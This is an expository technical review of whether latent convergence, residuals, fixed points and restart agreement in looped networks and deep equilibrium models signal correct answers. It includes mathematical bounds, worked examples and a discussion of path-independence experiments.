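# Latent convergence and fixed points as signals of model confidence and error

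## Convergence in neural networks and how a confidence signal is tested

A neural network turns an input into an answer by updating a hidden state, a vector of internal numbers that researchers also call the latent state. In many networks, the updates shrink as the computation goes on, until the state hardly changes. This is called latent convergence. The question is whether a network's answer is more likely to be right when its latent state has converged.

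If convergence of a network's latent state indicated a correct answer, it would be a useful confidence signal, because anyone who runs the network can measure how much the state moves without an answer key or a second system to check the work. The link is plausible because a solver that has found a consistent solution has nothing left to fix, but a solver can also stop moving because it is stuck.

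### States that stop moving

The cleanest setting is a looped network, which applies one block of layers, with the same weights, again and again. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, a study of small puzzle-solving networks, write the loop as

z(k+1) = f(z(k); x)

where x is the input, z(k) is the hidden state after k updates and f is the block. A run starts from some initial state z(0), and after the last update an output layer decodes the state into an answer. A fixed point is a state that f leaves unchanged, so that z = f(z; x). Once a run reaches one, further iterations cannot alter the answer.

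Some runs never reach a fixed point. They may enter a limit cycle, repeating the same sequence of states indefinitely, or they may drift. An attractor is a fixed point or cycle that nearby states move towards, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. One input can have several attractors, and none of them has to correspond to the correct answer. A stable fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer is called a spurious fixed point.

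Spurious fixed points do occur. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows two runs of a Sudoku network that almost stop moving within 512 updates. One ends on the correct grid. The other, with a final movement of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, ends on a grid that satisfies every row, column and box but changes one of the puzzle's given digits. Runs that cycle can also end up right or wrong. On Tapa, a shading puzzle, a run repeated every seven updates and was wrong. On Light-Up, a puzzle about placing lamps, a run repeated every three updates and was right, even though its state moved about twice as far per step as in the Tapa run. These four illustrative runs show that convergence doesn't guarantee a correct answer and that failing to converge doesn't guarantee a wrong one, but they can't show how often either exception occurs.

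*Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) allows an estimate of how often a network's failures come from settling on a wrong answer. It divides the Sudoku failures of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small looped solver, into runs that did not converge and runs that settled into a spurious attractor. The paper's own model solved 89.9% of the puzzles in the first group, 98.0% of those in the second and 90.9% of all the puzzles TRM failed. If the two groups cover all the failures, these figures imply that spurious attractors account for roughly one in eight. In that case, most of TRM's wrong answers came from runs that were still changing, which a convergence signal could in principle catch, and the rest came from runs that had settled, which it would miss. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also attributes the failures of TRM's predecessor partly to wrong fixed points.

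### What one can measure

The basic signal is the residual, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, the distance between a hidden state z and its update f(z; x). It is zero at a fixed point. Under plain iteration the residual equals the step size, and many papers use the two terms interchangeably. But Huang and colleagues damp their updates, moving the state only part of the way to f(z; x) and adding a little noise, so their step size differs from the residual. Heavier damping would make the steps smaller without bringing the state closer to a fixed point. A small residual also does not guarantee that a fixed point is nearby, unless f shrinks distances in that region.

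Hidden states differ in size, so researchers often divide the step by the length of the state to get a relative step size. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this measure to count how many steps a token (a word or piece of a word) takes to settle. A token has converged from the first iteration after which its relative change stays below 2% for the rest of the observed run. The change has to stay below 2% because a state can slow down and then speed up again. By this definition, tokens in one text run through Huginn, a looped language model, settled at different depths, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. Position in the text explained little of this variation (a rank correlation of 0.14). Because convergence is defined for each token, researchers have to choose how to combine the tokens into one score for an answer.

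Another option is to measure convergence on the output instead of the hidden state. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the paper that introduced Huginn. They compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the next-token probabilities at two successive iterations, and stop when it falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴. This measure misses changes in the hidden state that don't affect the output. Whether that is a defect depends on the decision margin, which is how far the hidden state can move before the decoded answer changes. If the margin is wide, the answer can stop changing long before the hidden state does.

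The remaining signals measure agreement between restarts. A restart is a new run on the same input from a different initial hidden state, and a network is path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any initial state. Huginn begins every run from a random state, and Geiping and colleagues report the same kinds of trajectory whatever the initial state. Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) ran a maze network from eight initial states while varying how strongly the input influences the hidden state. When that strength was set well above its trained value, all eight runs went straight to the same point, which no longer solved the maze.

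### The networks in question

In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that networks which reuse one layer tend towards a fixed point as depth grows. They built the deep equilibrium model (DEQ), a network whose output is that fixed point. Instead of applying the layer f repeatedly, a DEQ uses a numerical solver to look for a state z that satisfies f(z; x) − z = 0 for the input x. They used Broyden's method, which chooses each step using a running estimate of how the residual, f(z; x) − z, responds to changes in z. This estimate takes little compute to update. The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches its iteration limit, so a DEQ can return an answer without having converged.

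Solvers have improved since. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, note that Anderson's method has become popular because it needs less computation. Their own DEQ variant, which computes exact gradients in training, predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the original (a perplexity of 23.2 against 24.0, where lower is better) with 12 evaluations of f instead of 30. *Solve the Loop* (2026) trains a network whose first guess lies close to the fixed point, so that the solver soon needs only its minimum number of iterations. This makes the model faster, but the number of steps to settle then barely varies, so it can provide little information about any particular answer.

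Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, uses two layers to read the text in, a repeated block of four layers, and two layers to produce the prediction. Its training used a random number of repetitions, averaging 32, and never explicitly pushed the state to a fixed point. The states of many tokens converge anyway, but Geiping and colleagues also saw states that orbit, for instance on a number in an arithmetic problem, and states that drift steadily in one direction. They suggest that the model may use such motion to compute, in which case a state that keeps moving does not indicate a problem. Ouro, another family of looped language models, repeats its whole stack of layers up to a fixed maximum, and *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the learned gate that estimates after each pass whether to stop.

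Much of the direct evidence comes from small puzzle solvers. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called HRM, which has 27 million parameters in two modules. The fast module runs for several steps towards a local equilibrium, then the slow module updates once and starts the fast one towards a new equilibrium. The fast module's residual therefore spikes by design after each slow update, so its value depends on when it is measured.

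HRM's training method assumed that both modules reach a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) disputed this in *Less is More*, because the slow module's residual stays clearly above zero at every step in HRM's own published plot, and that plot used longer cycles than any of the experiments. The paper proposed TRM instead, a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters and no fixed-point assumption. TRM solved 87% of a set of hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM, so a network evidently doesn't need to reach a fixed point to get answers right. Huang and colleagues accept the point about exact fixed points but defend a weaker claim, that the states of such networks move towards attractors.

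Ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do not loop. Each layer has its own weights, so the update is z(k+1) = fₖ(z(k); x), with a different function at every step. Because no single function is applied repeatedly, a transformer's state can be called a fixed point only by analogy. A looped network's state stays put once an update leaves it exactly unchanged, since every later update is the same. But if a transformer's state barely changes between layers 20 and 21, layer 22 may still change it a great deal. When Wang and colleagues plotted the changes in a conventional deep network, the large ones came in the first and last layers, with little change in between.

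Bai and colleagues showed that a loop with a wider hidden state can reproduce any deep network. McCallum and colleagues describe that wider state as holding the states of all the layers side by side. Such a loop reaches an exact fixed point for every input after as many passes as the network has layers, so its convergence does not indicate whether an answer is right or wrong.

Researchers can compare the answers that different layers of an ordinary network would give. An early-exit network stops before its last layer when its answer meets a rule, such as several layers in a row agreeing. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from the hidden states.

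### Learned halting

Some networks learn when to stop updating. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) adds a halting unit that runs after every update, and its training objective penalizes each extra step. TRM keeps the halting unit but drops the penalty, and trains the unit to predict whether the current answer is correct.

*Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) explains that TRM also outputs only the last answer, whereas Graves's method blends the outputs of all the steps. The change in the training target matters more here, because a classifier trained on right and wrong answers determines when TRM halts. The number of steps before halting is therefore not a direct measure of convergence speed, and good results from using it as a confidence signal are partly due to the classifier.

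### Scoring a confidence signal

Researchers test a confidence signal by running the network on questions with known answers and recording the signal and whether each answer is right. Two puzzle sets appear repeatedly in these tests. Sudoku-Extreme, from Wang and colleagues, contains 9 × 9 Sudokus on which a strong conventional solver must backtrack 22 times on average, and an answer counts as right only if every cell is correct. Maze-Unique, from Huang and colleagues, contains 2,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, each with exactly one shortest path from start to goal. They built it because most mazes in the earlier set, Maze-Hard, have several shortest paths, but the answer key lists only one. A network that settles on another valid path can be marked wrong, which makes the convergence signal look less accurate than it is.

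A confidence signal is usually scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a network gives three correct answers, with residuals 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and two wrong ones, with residuals 0.03 and 0.10. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has the smaller residual in all but 0.05 against 0.03. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

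A signal's AUROC depends on the network in which it is measured. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the output distribution changed between successive steps on Sudoku-Extreme. In a conventionally trained network, this change predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 in a network trained with the paper's own method.

AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks answers, so it doesn't measure calibration. A calibrated signal gives probabilities that match outcomes, so about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. Squaring every residual in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.83, and neither the residuals nor their squares are probabilities. Converting them to probabilities would require fitting a function on other questions, and that function could fail when the questions change.

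Selective answering is closer to how people would use a signal. The network answers only when the signal passes a threshold, and the researcher reports how many questions it answered and how many of those answers were right. In the example, a threshold of 0.02 gives two answers, both correct. A threshold of 0.03 adds a wrong answer, which lowers accuracy to 67%. A threshold of 0.05 gives four answers at 75% accuracy, and answering everything gives 60%. The 0.02 threshold avoids errors but discards a third of the correct answers, which readers can't tell from the AUROC of 0.83 alone.

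If easy puzzles settle quickly and hard ones slowly, the residual will rank answers pooled across puzzles well just by tracking difficulty. Choosing among several runs on the same puzzle removes this effect. Huang and colleagues pick the run with the smallest average residual over its last three iterations and compare this choice with a majority vote of all the runs. Choosing by residual could beat the vote after they changed the training, but could lose to it on plain TRM. They describe convergence as "a learned proxy" rather than a certificate.

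Any convergence signal has to beat baselines that take little computation. The two common ones are majority vote and the probability that the network assigns to its own answer, which requires no extra computation. The choice of baseline can change how impressive a result looks. Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, ran three TRMs on four rotations of each Sudoku and kept the answer of whichever run halted first. This solved 97.2% of puzzles, against 91.5% for averaging the probabilities of all twelve runs, and took about a tenth of the steps. But a table in the same paper reports 97.3% for a different method, which runs eight transformed copies of each puzzle. Compared with that method, keeping the first answer saves computation but doesn't improve accuracy.

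### Three questions to keep apart

Papers on this subject often move between three questions as if they were one:

1. Has the computation settled?
2. Would more computation change the answer?
3. Is the answer correct?

A small residual suggests that the computation has settled. Whether more computation would change the answer also depends on the decision margin and on what later iterations do. A network is depth-safe if further iterations do not damage an answer it has already reached. The opposite is overthinking, in which further iterations or layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An early-exit test usually measures only whether stopping is harmless. When Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop early, its score on a conversation benchmark went from 5.63 to 5.56, so the skipped iterations had contributed little. Stopping early would also change the score little if the answers were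 stable but wrong.

Learned halting units differ in the same way. TRM's unit learns from whether the answer is correct, while Ouro's gate, in its second stage of training, learns from whether another pass lowers the prediction error. Ouro's exit step also depends on a term that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the model, added earlier in training. The term rewards a spread of exit steps, because without it the gate drifted towards always using the maximum. An early exit from Ouro is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, since another pass may also fail to help when the model cannot answer the question.

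## What a small residual proves mathematically

Many small steps can cover a long distance, so a small residual guarantees a nearby fixed point only under an assumption about the update f, usually that f is a contraction.

### From a small residual to a nearby fixed point

A map f is a contraction on a region if there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two states a and b in the region,

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

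(The formulas here omit the input x because it stays the same throughout a run.) Each update then shrinks the distance between any two states to at most L times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922), a map that contracts the whole state space has exactly one fixed point, and plain iteration converges to it from any starting state. A trained network may contract only within one basin, but that is enough for the following derivation, which Huang and colleagues give in an appendix.

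Let p be the fixed point in the basin and z the current state. A detour from z to p by way of f(z) can't be shorter than the direct route, so

‖z − p‖ ≤ ‖z − f(z)‖ + ‖f(z) − p‖

The first term on the right is the residual, r. Because p = f(p), the second term equals ‖f(z) − f(p)‖, which is at most L‖z − p‖. Substituting gives

‖z − p‖ ≤ r + L‖z − p‖

and solving for the distance gives

‖z − p‖ ≤ r / (1 − L)

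Because the bound divides the residual by 1 − L, the same residual can correspond to very different distances from the fixed point. The function f(z) = 0.9z + 0.1 has its fixed point at 1. At z = 0.9 the next state is 0.91, so the residual is 0.01 and the distance to the fixed point is 0.1. The function f(z) = 0.99z + 0.01 also has its fixed point at 1. At z = 0 the next state is 0.01, so the residual is still 0.01, but the distance is 1. The bound is exact in both cases, and the tenfold difference in distance comes entirely from L, which is 0.9 for the first function and 0.99 for the second.

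A large residual is easier to interpret because it means the state is not close to the fixed point. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the distance of r / (1 + L), which is more than half the residual.

L is hard to estimate from a run because the observed ratio of one residual to the previous one gives only a lower bound on L, while the distance formula needs an upper bound. Under a contraction, each residual is at most L times the previous one, as *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves for a looped transformer, but the ratio can be well below L. For example, if one part of the state settles at a rate of 0.5 and another at 0.99, the early ratios mostly reflect the fast part.

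Rounding adds to the problem. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026), which proves the same bound for DEQs, notes that the residual in the formula must include the error in computing f. With L = 0.999, a rounding error of one millionth makes the distance to the fixed point uncertain by one thousandth.

Some networks that settle reliably are not contractions in the ordinary sense at all. In the successful networks that Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, trained, one update can stretch some small differences four- or fivefold, even though all differences die out over many updates. A map on pairs of numbers shows what this does to the bound:

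f(a, b) = (0.5a + 4b, 0.5b)

Repeated updates bring every starting pair to (0, 0), eventually roughly halving the state at each step. But at (8, 1) the next state is (8, 0.5), so the residual is 0.5 while the distance to the fixed point is about 8.1. Putting the long-run rate of 0.5 into the formula would give a distance of at most 1. Near an attracting fixed point whose long-run rate is below 1, the update does contract under some measure of distance. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) uses this standard result in several proofs. The result partly restores the bound, but converting back to ordinary distance introduces a constant that can be large.

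### From a nearby fixed point to a correct answer

Being near a fixed point matters only if the states around it decode to the right answer. Huang and colleagues add a condition for this, based on the decision margin. The output layer gives each possible symbol a score at each position, such as each cell of a Sudoku, and picks the symbol with the highest score. At the fixed point p, take the gap between the correct symbol's score and the best wrong symbol's score at every position, and let γ be the smallest of these gaps. Let G be a number such that moving the state by a distance d changes no gap by more than Gd. Every state in the basin within γ/G of p then decodes to the correct answer. Combining this with the contraction bound gives a sufficient condition for a correct answer:

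r < (1 − L)γ / G

Suppose γ is 2, G is 4 and L is 0.9. States within 0.5 of the fixed point decode correctly, and a residual below 0.05 guarantees that the state is that close. If L is 0.99 instead, the residual must be below 0.005. No single residual threshold therefore suits every network, or even every input to one network, because L, γ and G can all vary.

The argument depends most heavily on the premise that p decodes to the correct answer. If p decodes to a wrong grid, and γ is the margin by which that grid beats its competitors, every step of the proof still holds, and a small enough residual guarantees the wrong grid. A small enough residual therefore proves only that z decodes to the same answer as p. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and write that a low residual near a spurious attractor "certifies convergence, not correctness".

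In principle, a careful analysis of the network could determine L, γ and G. Whether p is correct depends instead on how the network's fixed points relate to the task. Establishing this for a particular input requires checking the answer, which a confidence signal is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two runs with identical residuals

A one-dimensional example shows that the missing premise doesn't follow from the residual. The example uses f(z) = tanh(2z), where tanh is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. One run starts at 0.1 and another at −0.1.

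| Updates | Run from 0.1 | Run from −0.1 | Residual in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.197 | −0.197 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.636 | −0.636 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.854 | −0.854 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.936 | −0.936 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.954 | −0.954 | 0.003 |

The runs approach fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96. Because tanh(−2z) = −tanh(2z), the runs are mirror images and have the same residual at every step. If the output layer outputs the sign and the correct answer is "positive", the first run is right and the second is wrong. Any score computed from the residuals is the same for both, even if it uses the whole history or comes from a trained classifier. The contraction bound applies near both fixed points and gives the same guarantee for both runs.

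This map has a third fixed point, at 0, which is unstable because f roughly doubles small numbers, so states near 0 move away from it. At z = 0.001 the residual is about 0.001, smaller than any in the table, but the run still has almost the whole distance to 0.96 to cover. A small residual can therefore occur near a fixed point that the run is moving away from.

In a real network the competing fixed points need not be mirror images, so their residuals could differ usefully. Training might make the network's state settle faster or more completely at correct attractors than at wrong ones. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and wrong states can have extremely small residuals. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* reports the relative step size at 20 saved wrong states in each of three trained puzzle networks, with medians between 2 and 5 parts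 in ten million. The paper also uses computer-assisted proofs to analyse wrong attracting fixed points in small networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus, so such points are not just an artefact of stopping runs too early.

One of that paper's experiments closely resembles the tanh example. The researchers added a guessed digit to a Sudoku as if it were one of the given digits, then ran the network on the altered puzzle. They tried 128 combinations of puzzle and guess. From a fresh start, 37 of them led to the correct solution. None of those 37 did when the run began from a wrong state saved earlier, even though the guess stayed in place for all 512 updates. The guess initially disturbed the saved states, typically moving them by about 3% in one update, but they settled again. By the end, no run was moving by more than about 2.5 millionths of its size per update. The same network with the same input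 could therefore settle in a right or a wrong state, depending on where it started.

### When an answer can no longer change

An easier thing to prove is that the current answer is final. Viakhirev and colleagues do this without assuming a contraction. Let δ(t) be the size of the step that the state takes at time t, and let R(t) be the remaining path length, the sum of that step and all later ones:

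R(t) = δ(t) + δ(t+1) + δ(t+2) + …

Let μ be the decision margin at the current state z(t), defined here as the radius of the largest ball around z(t) in which every state decodes to the same answer. If R(t) is less than μ, the answer never changes again.

The straight-line distance from z(t) to any later state z(s) is at most the total length of the steps between them, which is at most R(t) and therefore less than μ. So z(s) lies inside the ball and decodes to the same answer.

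Suppose the current step is 0.08, each later step is half the one before, and the margin is 0.2. The remaining path is 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 + … = 0.16, which is less than the margin, so the answer can no longer change. If each step is instead 0.9 times the one before, the remaining path is 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8, and the state might still move beyond the margin. The remaining path falls below 0.2 after 14 more updates, and if the margin is still 0.2 at that point, the answer can no longer change. For a contraction with factor L and current step r, the remaining path is at most r / (1 − L), which also bounds the distance to the fixed point.

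A small residual doesn't prove that the answer will stay the same. Let f(z) = z − 0.01, let the answer be the sign of z, and start at z = 10. The residual is 0.01 at every step, but the answer turns negative after 1,000 updates. Someone who stopped after 500 updates would have seen no sign of that change. The map is not a contraction and has no fixed point, and the total length of its remaining steps is infinite.

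Steps that shrink towards zero don't guarantee convergence either. Viakhirev and colleagues give the example of steps of size 1/u, where u counts the updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A state that starts at 10 and takes these steps downwards crosses zero at the 12,367th update, when the step size is about 0.00008. A residual threshold of 0.0001 would have stopped the run at about the 10,000th update, before its answer changed.

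A single fixed update can produce steps of nearly this kind. Take f(z) = z + e^(−z), starting from 0. The steps shrink roughly like 1/u, but the state grows without limit, because e^(−z) is never zero and so the map has no fixed point. The map looks like a contraction because it brings any two positive states closer together. But the factor by which it shrinks distances approaches 1 as z grows, so Banach's theorem, which needs a single L below 1 that works everywhere, does not apply.

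Applying the stabilisation result to a real run requires estimating an infinite sum from a finite number of steps. Viakhirev and colleagues do this by extrapolating the decay of the recorded steps, and they state that the guarantee holds only while the decay persists. It may not persist, because a run can also slow down temporarily as it passes an unstable fixed point.

The margin is also hard to measure in most networks, because the output layer can react strongly to some small movements of the state. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by making the hidden state a table of probabilities, with one row per cell. If the probabilities of the two most likely digits in a cell differ by more than twice the size of the cell's next step, measured by total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), the leading digit can't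 change on that step. This condition can be checked directly, but it covers only one step at a time.

Even if every quantity were measured perfectly, the result would show only that the model's answer will no longer change, not that it is correct. The proof uses the decoder, the steps and the margin but not the correct answer, so it applies to a wrong answer with a wide margin just as it does to a right one. Viakhirev and colleagues note that a large margin can surround a confidently wrong state, and some of their trained networks settle firmly but get almost every puzzle wrong.

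The result suggests how the timing of convergence might help identify wrong answers. If the steps decay at a steady rate, the guaranteed freezing time gets later as the margin gets smaller or the early steps get larger. If a network's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, they would tend to freeze later, and a slow run would be a reason to doubt the answer. Whether wrong answers do have smaller margins depends on the network and its training, and has to be measured.

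### Networks with a single fixed point

Rival attractors cause much of the trouble, and several network designs rule them out in different ways.

The most direct approach is to force the update to be a contraction. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) does this for an image-classifying DEQ by limiting how much each operation can stretch differences. The original network normalised groups of features by dividing them by their standard deviation, which can stretch differences several hundredfold when the features barely vary. The new version only subtracts the mean. It also caps the size of the convolution weights after every training step, scales down the activation function, and replaces each sum of a state and its update with a weighted average. With the right settings, the whole update provably has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. The network ran up to 4.75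 times faster on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but was slightly less accurate.

A contraction is sufficient for a unique fixed point but not necessary. Monotone DEQs, which *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) describes as one of the main alternatives, restrict the weights less tightly. When the state is a single number and the activation is ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), the weight on the state only has to be below 1, and it can be arbitrarily negative. For example, the only fixed point of f(z) = ReLU(6 − 5z) is 1, but plain iteration from 0 alternates between 6 and 0 forever. Moving only a fifth of the way to f(z) at each step gives 1.2, 0.96, 1.008 and so on towards 1. Plain iteration can therefore fail to find a unique fixed point, and monotone DEQs rely on special solvers to find it.

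The networks that Gabor and colleagues propose have no negative weights and use activation functions that flatten out as their input grows. With suitable positive inputs, they have one fixed point, and plain iteration converges to it geometrically from any allowed starting state. Adding a small positive input to the tanh example gives f(z) = tanh(2z + 0.1), which still has a negative attractor if the state can be negative. These networks allow only states of zero or above, where f has a single fixed point.

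Brouwer's theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that any continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex region into itself has at least one fixed point. The possible tables of probabilities that Daulbaev and colleagues use as states form such a region, so their network has a fixed point whatever its weights. But it may have several, and plain iteration may not reach any of them. For example, tanh(2z) maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself and has three fixed points. In Daulbaev and colleagues' experiments, the network settled on a stable but wrong grid for a few test Sudokus.

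Looped transformers usually have no guarantee of being contractions after training. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* scales down the state before each pass through the layers, and the loop is a contraction if this scaling outweighs the most the layers can stretch differences between states. Daulbaev and colleagues tested the Sudoku network released with that paper on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 89% of them but never stopped at a fixed point. The median relative residual at the stopping point was 0.031, and none was below 0.001. On one puzzle they examined closely, the update was still magnifying some differences by about 3% per step when the network stopped. *Solve the Loop* proves geometric convergence under a local contraction assumption, but warns that an arbitrary trained transformer block may not satisfy it.

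Even when a network has several fixed points, it can be possible to certify which one it has reached. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* starts from an input whose fixed point is known, changes the input gradually, and follows the fixed point as it moves. Under stated conditions on the network, this identifies the fixed point at the end. The method doesn't rule out other fixed points or show that the one it followed gives the right answer.

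A unique fixed point doesn't show that the answer is correct either. A contractive DEQ with random, untrained weights has exactly one fixed point for every input, and the solver can drive its residual as close to zero as rounding allows, yet its classifications are no better than chance. Training makes the fixed point correct for some inputs but not others. Uniqueness also makes confidence signals less informative. Once the solver has converged, the residual is practically zero for right and wrong answers alike. Restarts all agree too, since uniqueness and convergence from every start together imply path independence. The speed of convergence can still differ between inputs, but neither extra iterations nor restarts can correct a wrong answer once the solver has converged.

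### Why the input has to stay in the loop

A network can also converge perfectly to an output that doesn't depend on the question. This happens if the input sets the initial state but isn't used in later updates. Suppose the input is the starting value of z, and each update applies f(z) = 0.9z + 0.1. Every run converges to 1. Labovich makes the general point that a contraction whose updates don't use the input has only one fixed point, and so gives the same output for every question.

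Dropping the contraction helps only a little. Labovich proves, under a mild technical assumption, that for almost every setting of the weights such a network has only isolated fixed points, and finitely many of them if normalisation keeps the states bounded. The input can then only select a basin. Similarly, a run of tanh(2z) that doesn't start at exactly 0 can end in only two places, and the starting value determines which. This selection is also difficult to train, because as a run converges to an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small change in the input on the final state shrinks exponentially, and the training signal that passes through the run fades too.

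Feeding the input into every update, which researchers call recall or input injection, removes the restriction. With f(z; x) = 0.9z + 0.1x, the map contracts exactly as before, but its fixed point is now x, so a different input gives a different result. Labovich proves more generally that when the loop converges to an attracting fixed point, that point varies smoothly with the injected input.

Labovich also trained small looped transformers with and without recall on chess, Sudoku and a task on strings of bits. On the harder test problems, the best network with recall beat the best one without it in every comparison. On the bit strings, the networks without recall scored 0% in every configuration. They were trained on strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of 512, and the longer system has different fixed points, so any basin selection they had learned did not help.

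Even with recall, the theorem applies only near a fixed point. It gives no estimate of the size of the basin of attraction, so a network can have a stable, input-dependent fixed point that decodes to the right answer and still start its runs from a state that never converges to it.

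## Restart tests on equilibrium models

A run's starting point can decide which basin it ends in, so an obvious check is to restart it from a different point. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) turned this check into a measure of path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They illustrate the property with two rules for updating a single number, z. Repeatedly replacing z with (z + 1)/2 brings it toward 1 from any starting value, whereas repeatedly replacing z with z + 1 gives a result that depends on the starting value and the number of updates.

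"Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation" hypothesizes that path independence explains why some looped networks and DEQs solve harder problems than those in their training data when given more iterations, while others get worse. If the final state depends only on the input, extra iterations bring the network closer to it. If the final state also depends on the starting state and the number of updates, a run longer than those in training can reach states that the network never learned to decode.

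### The Asymptotic Alignment score

Anil and colleagues call their measure the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Start both runs from the usual initial state, often all zeros, and solve for the fixed points p₁ and p₂.
2. Solve again with the fixed points swapped, so that the run on x₁ starts from p₂ and the run on x₂ starts from p₁. Call the new solutions q₁ and q₂.
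3. Take the cosine similarity of p₁ and q₁, and of p₂ and q₂, and average the two.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the states (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. In practice the researchers use larger batches and ten starts per input.

Starting from the solution to another problem makes the test hard, because the network has already settled there once. If the update made little use of the input, the run on x₁ would stay at p₂ and the score would be low. Swapping also tests starting states far from the original solution, which a measure of local sensitivity does not cover.

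Cosine similarity has no units, so scores from different networks are comparable. With ordinary distance, a network whose states were all twice as long would look twice as path dependent. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 although they are 5 apart. It also compares hidden states rather than answers, so two states with a wide decision margin can score well below 1 and still decode to the same answer.

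### Alignment and accuracy across networks

Most of the experiments use two tasks. In the prefix-sum task, the network takes a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and the tests used strings of up to 256 bits. In the maze task, the networks trained on 50,000 9 × 9 mazes, and the tests required them to mark the path in larger ones.

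Anil and colleagues trained 12 versions of each type of network in the prefix-sum comparison, varying the depth, the learning rate and whether they used weight normalization. They then ran every network for 512 solver iterations, at least 16 times as many as in training. Networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate at every string length. They show this in scatter plots with trend lines but report no correlation coefficient. The relationship was less clear when the networks ran for only as many iterations as in training. Smaller experiments on blurred digits, matrix inversion and a graph task showed the same pattern.

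A correlation across networks could come from some third factor, such as generally better training. The researchers therefore retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence:

- **Mixed starts:** about half the training examples started from zeros and half from random noise.
- **Random depth:** the number of iterations varied from one training pass to the next.
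- **Alignment penalty:** the training loss rose when runs on the same input from different random starts ended in similar states.

The first two changes raised both alignment and accuracy, and the penalty lowered both. These results are better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is. But random depth is a doubtful test because it also directly trains a network to answer after different numbers of iterations, which could improve accuracy by itself. Mixed starts are a cleaner intervention because they don't change the number of iterations.

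To check that a high score was not due to lucky starts, they used an optimizer to search for a starting state that would push the final state as far as possible from the original one.

| Task | Network | Alignment | Accuracy | Alignment from worst start found | Accuracy from worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 mazes | Path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 13 × 13 mazes | Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
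| 64-bit prefix sums | Path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 64-bit prefix sums | Path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The contrast is stark, but the two kinds of network had different iteration limits. The path-independent ones could run for 500 iterations, while the path-dependent ones ran for at most 12 on mazes and 11 on prefix sums, because longer runs made them less accurate. The effect of a bad start therefore had much less time to fade in the path-dependent networks.

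The network in the first row had an alignment of only 0.32, yet 87% of its answers from the normal start were right. Disagreement between restarts can therefore be a poor reason to reject an answer from a network that hasn't learned to reach the same final state from different starting states.

### Alignment on single answers

Anil and colleagues also tested the score on individual predictions. They ran the 12 prefix-sum networks trained with mixed starts on 300 strings at each of five lengths, from 16 to 256 bits, and recorded each prediction's alignment score and whether the answer was right. They found that scores were mostly high for right answers and low for wrong ones, so they suggest using alignment as a sanity check that needs no labels, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

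This experiment directly tests a convergence-related signal against correctness, but it reports only a histogram, with no AUROC and no accuracy at a chosen threshold. It also covers only the best-performing group of networks from the interventions. The histogram pools 12 networks and five string lengths, so the score may partly reflect which strings are harder or which networks are worse.

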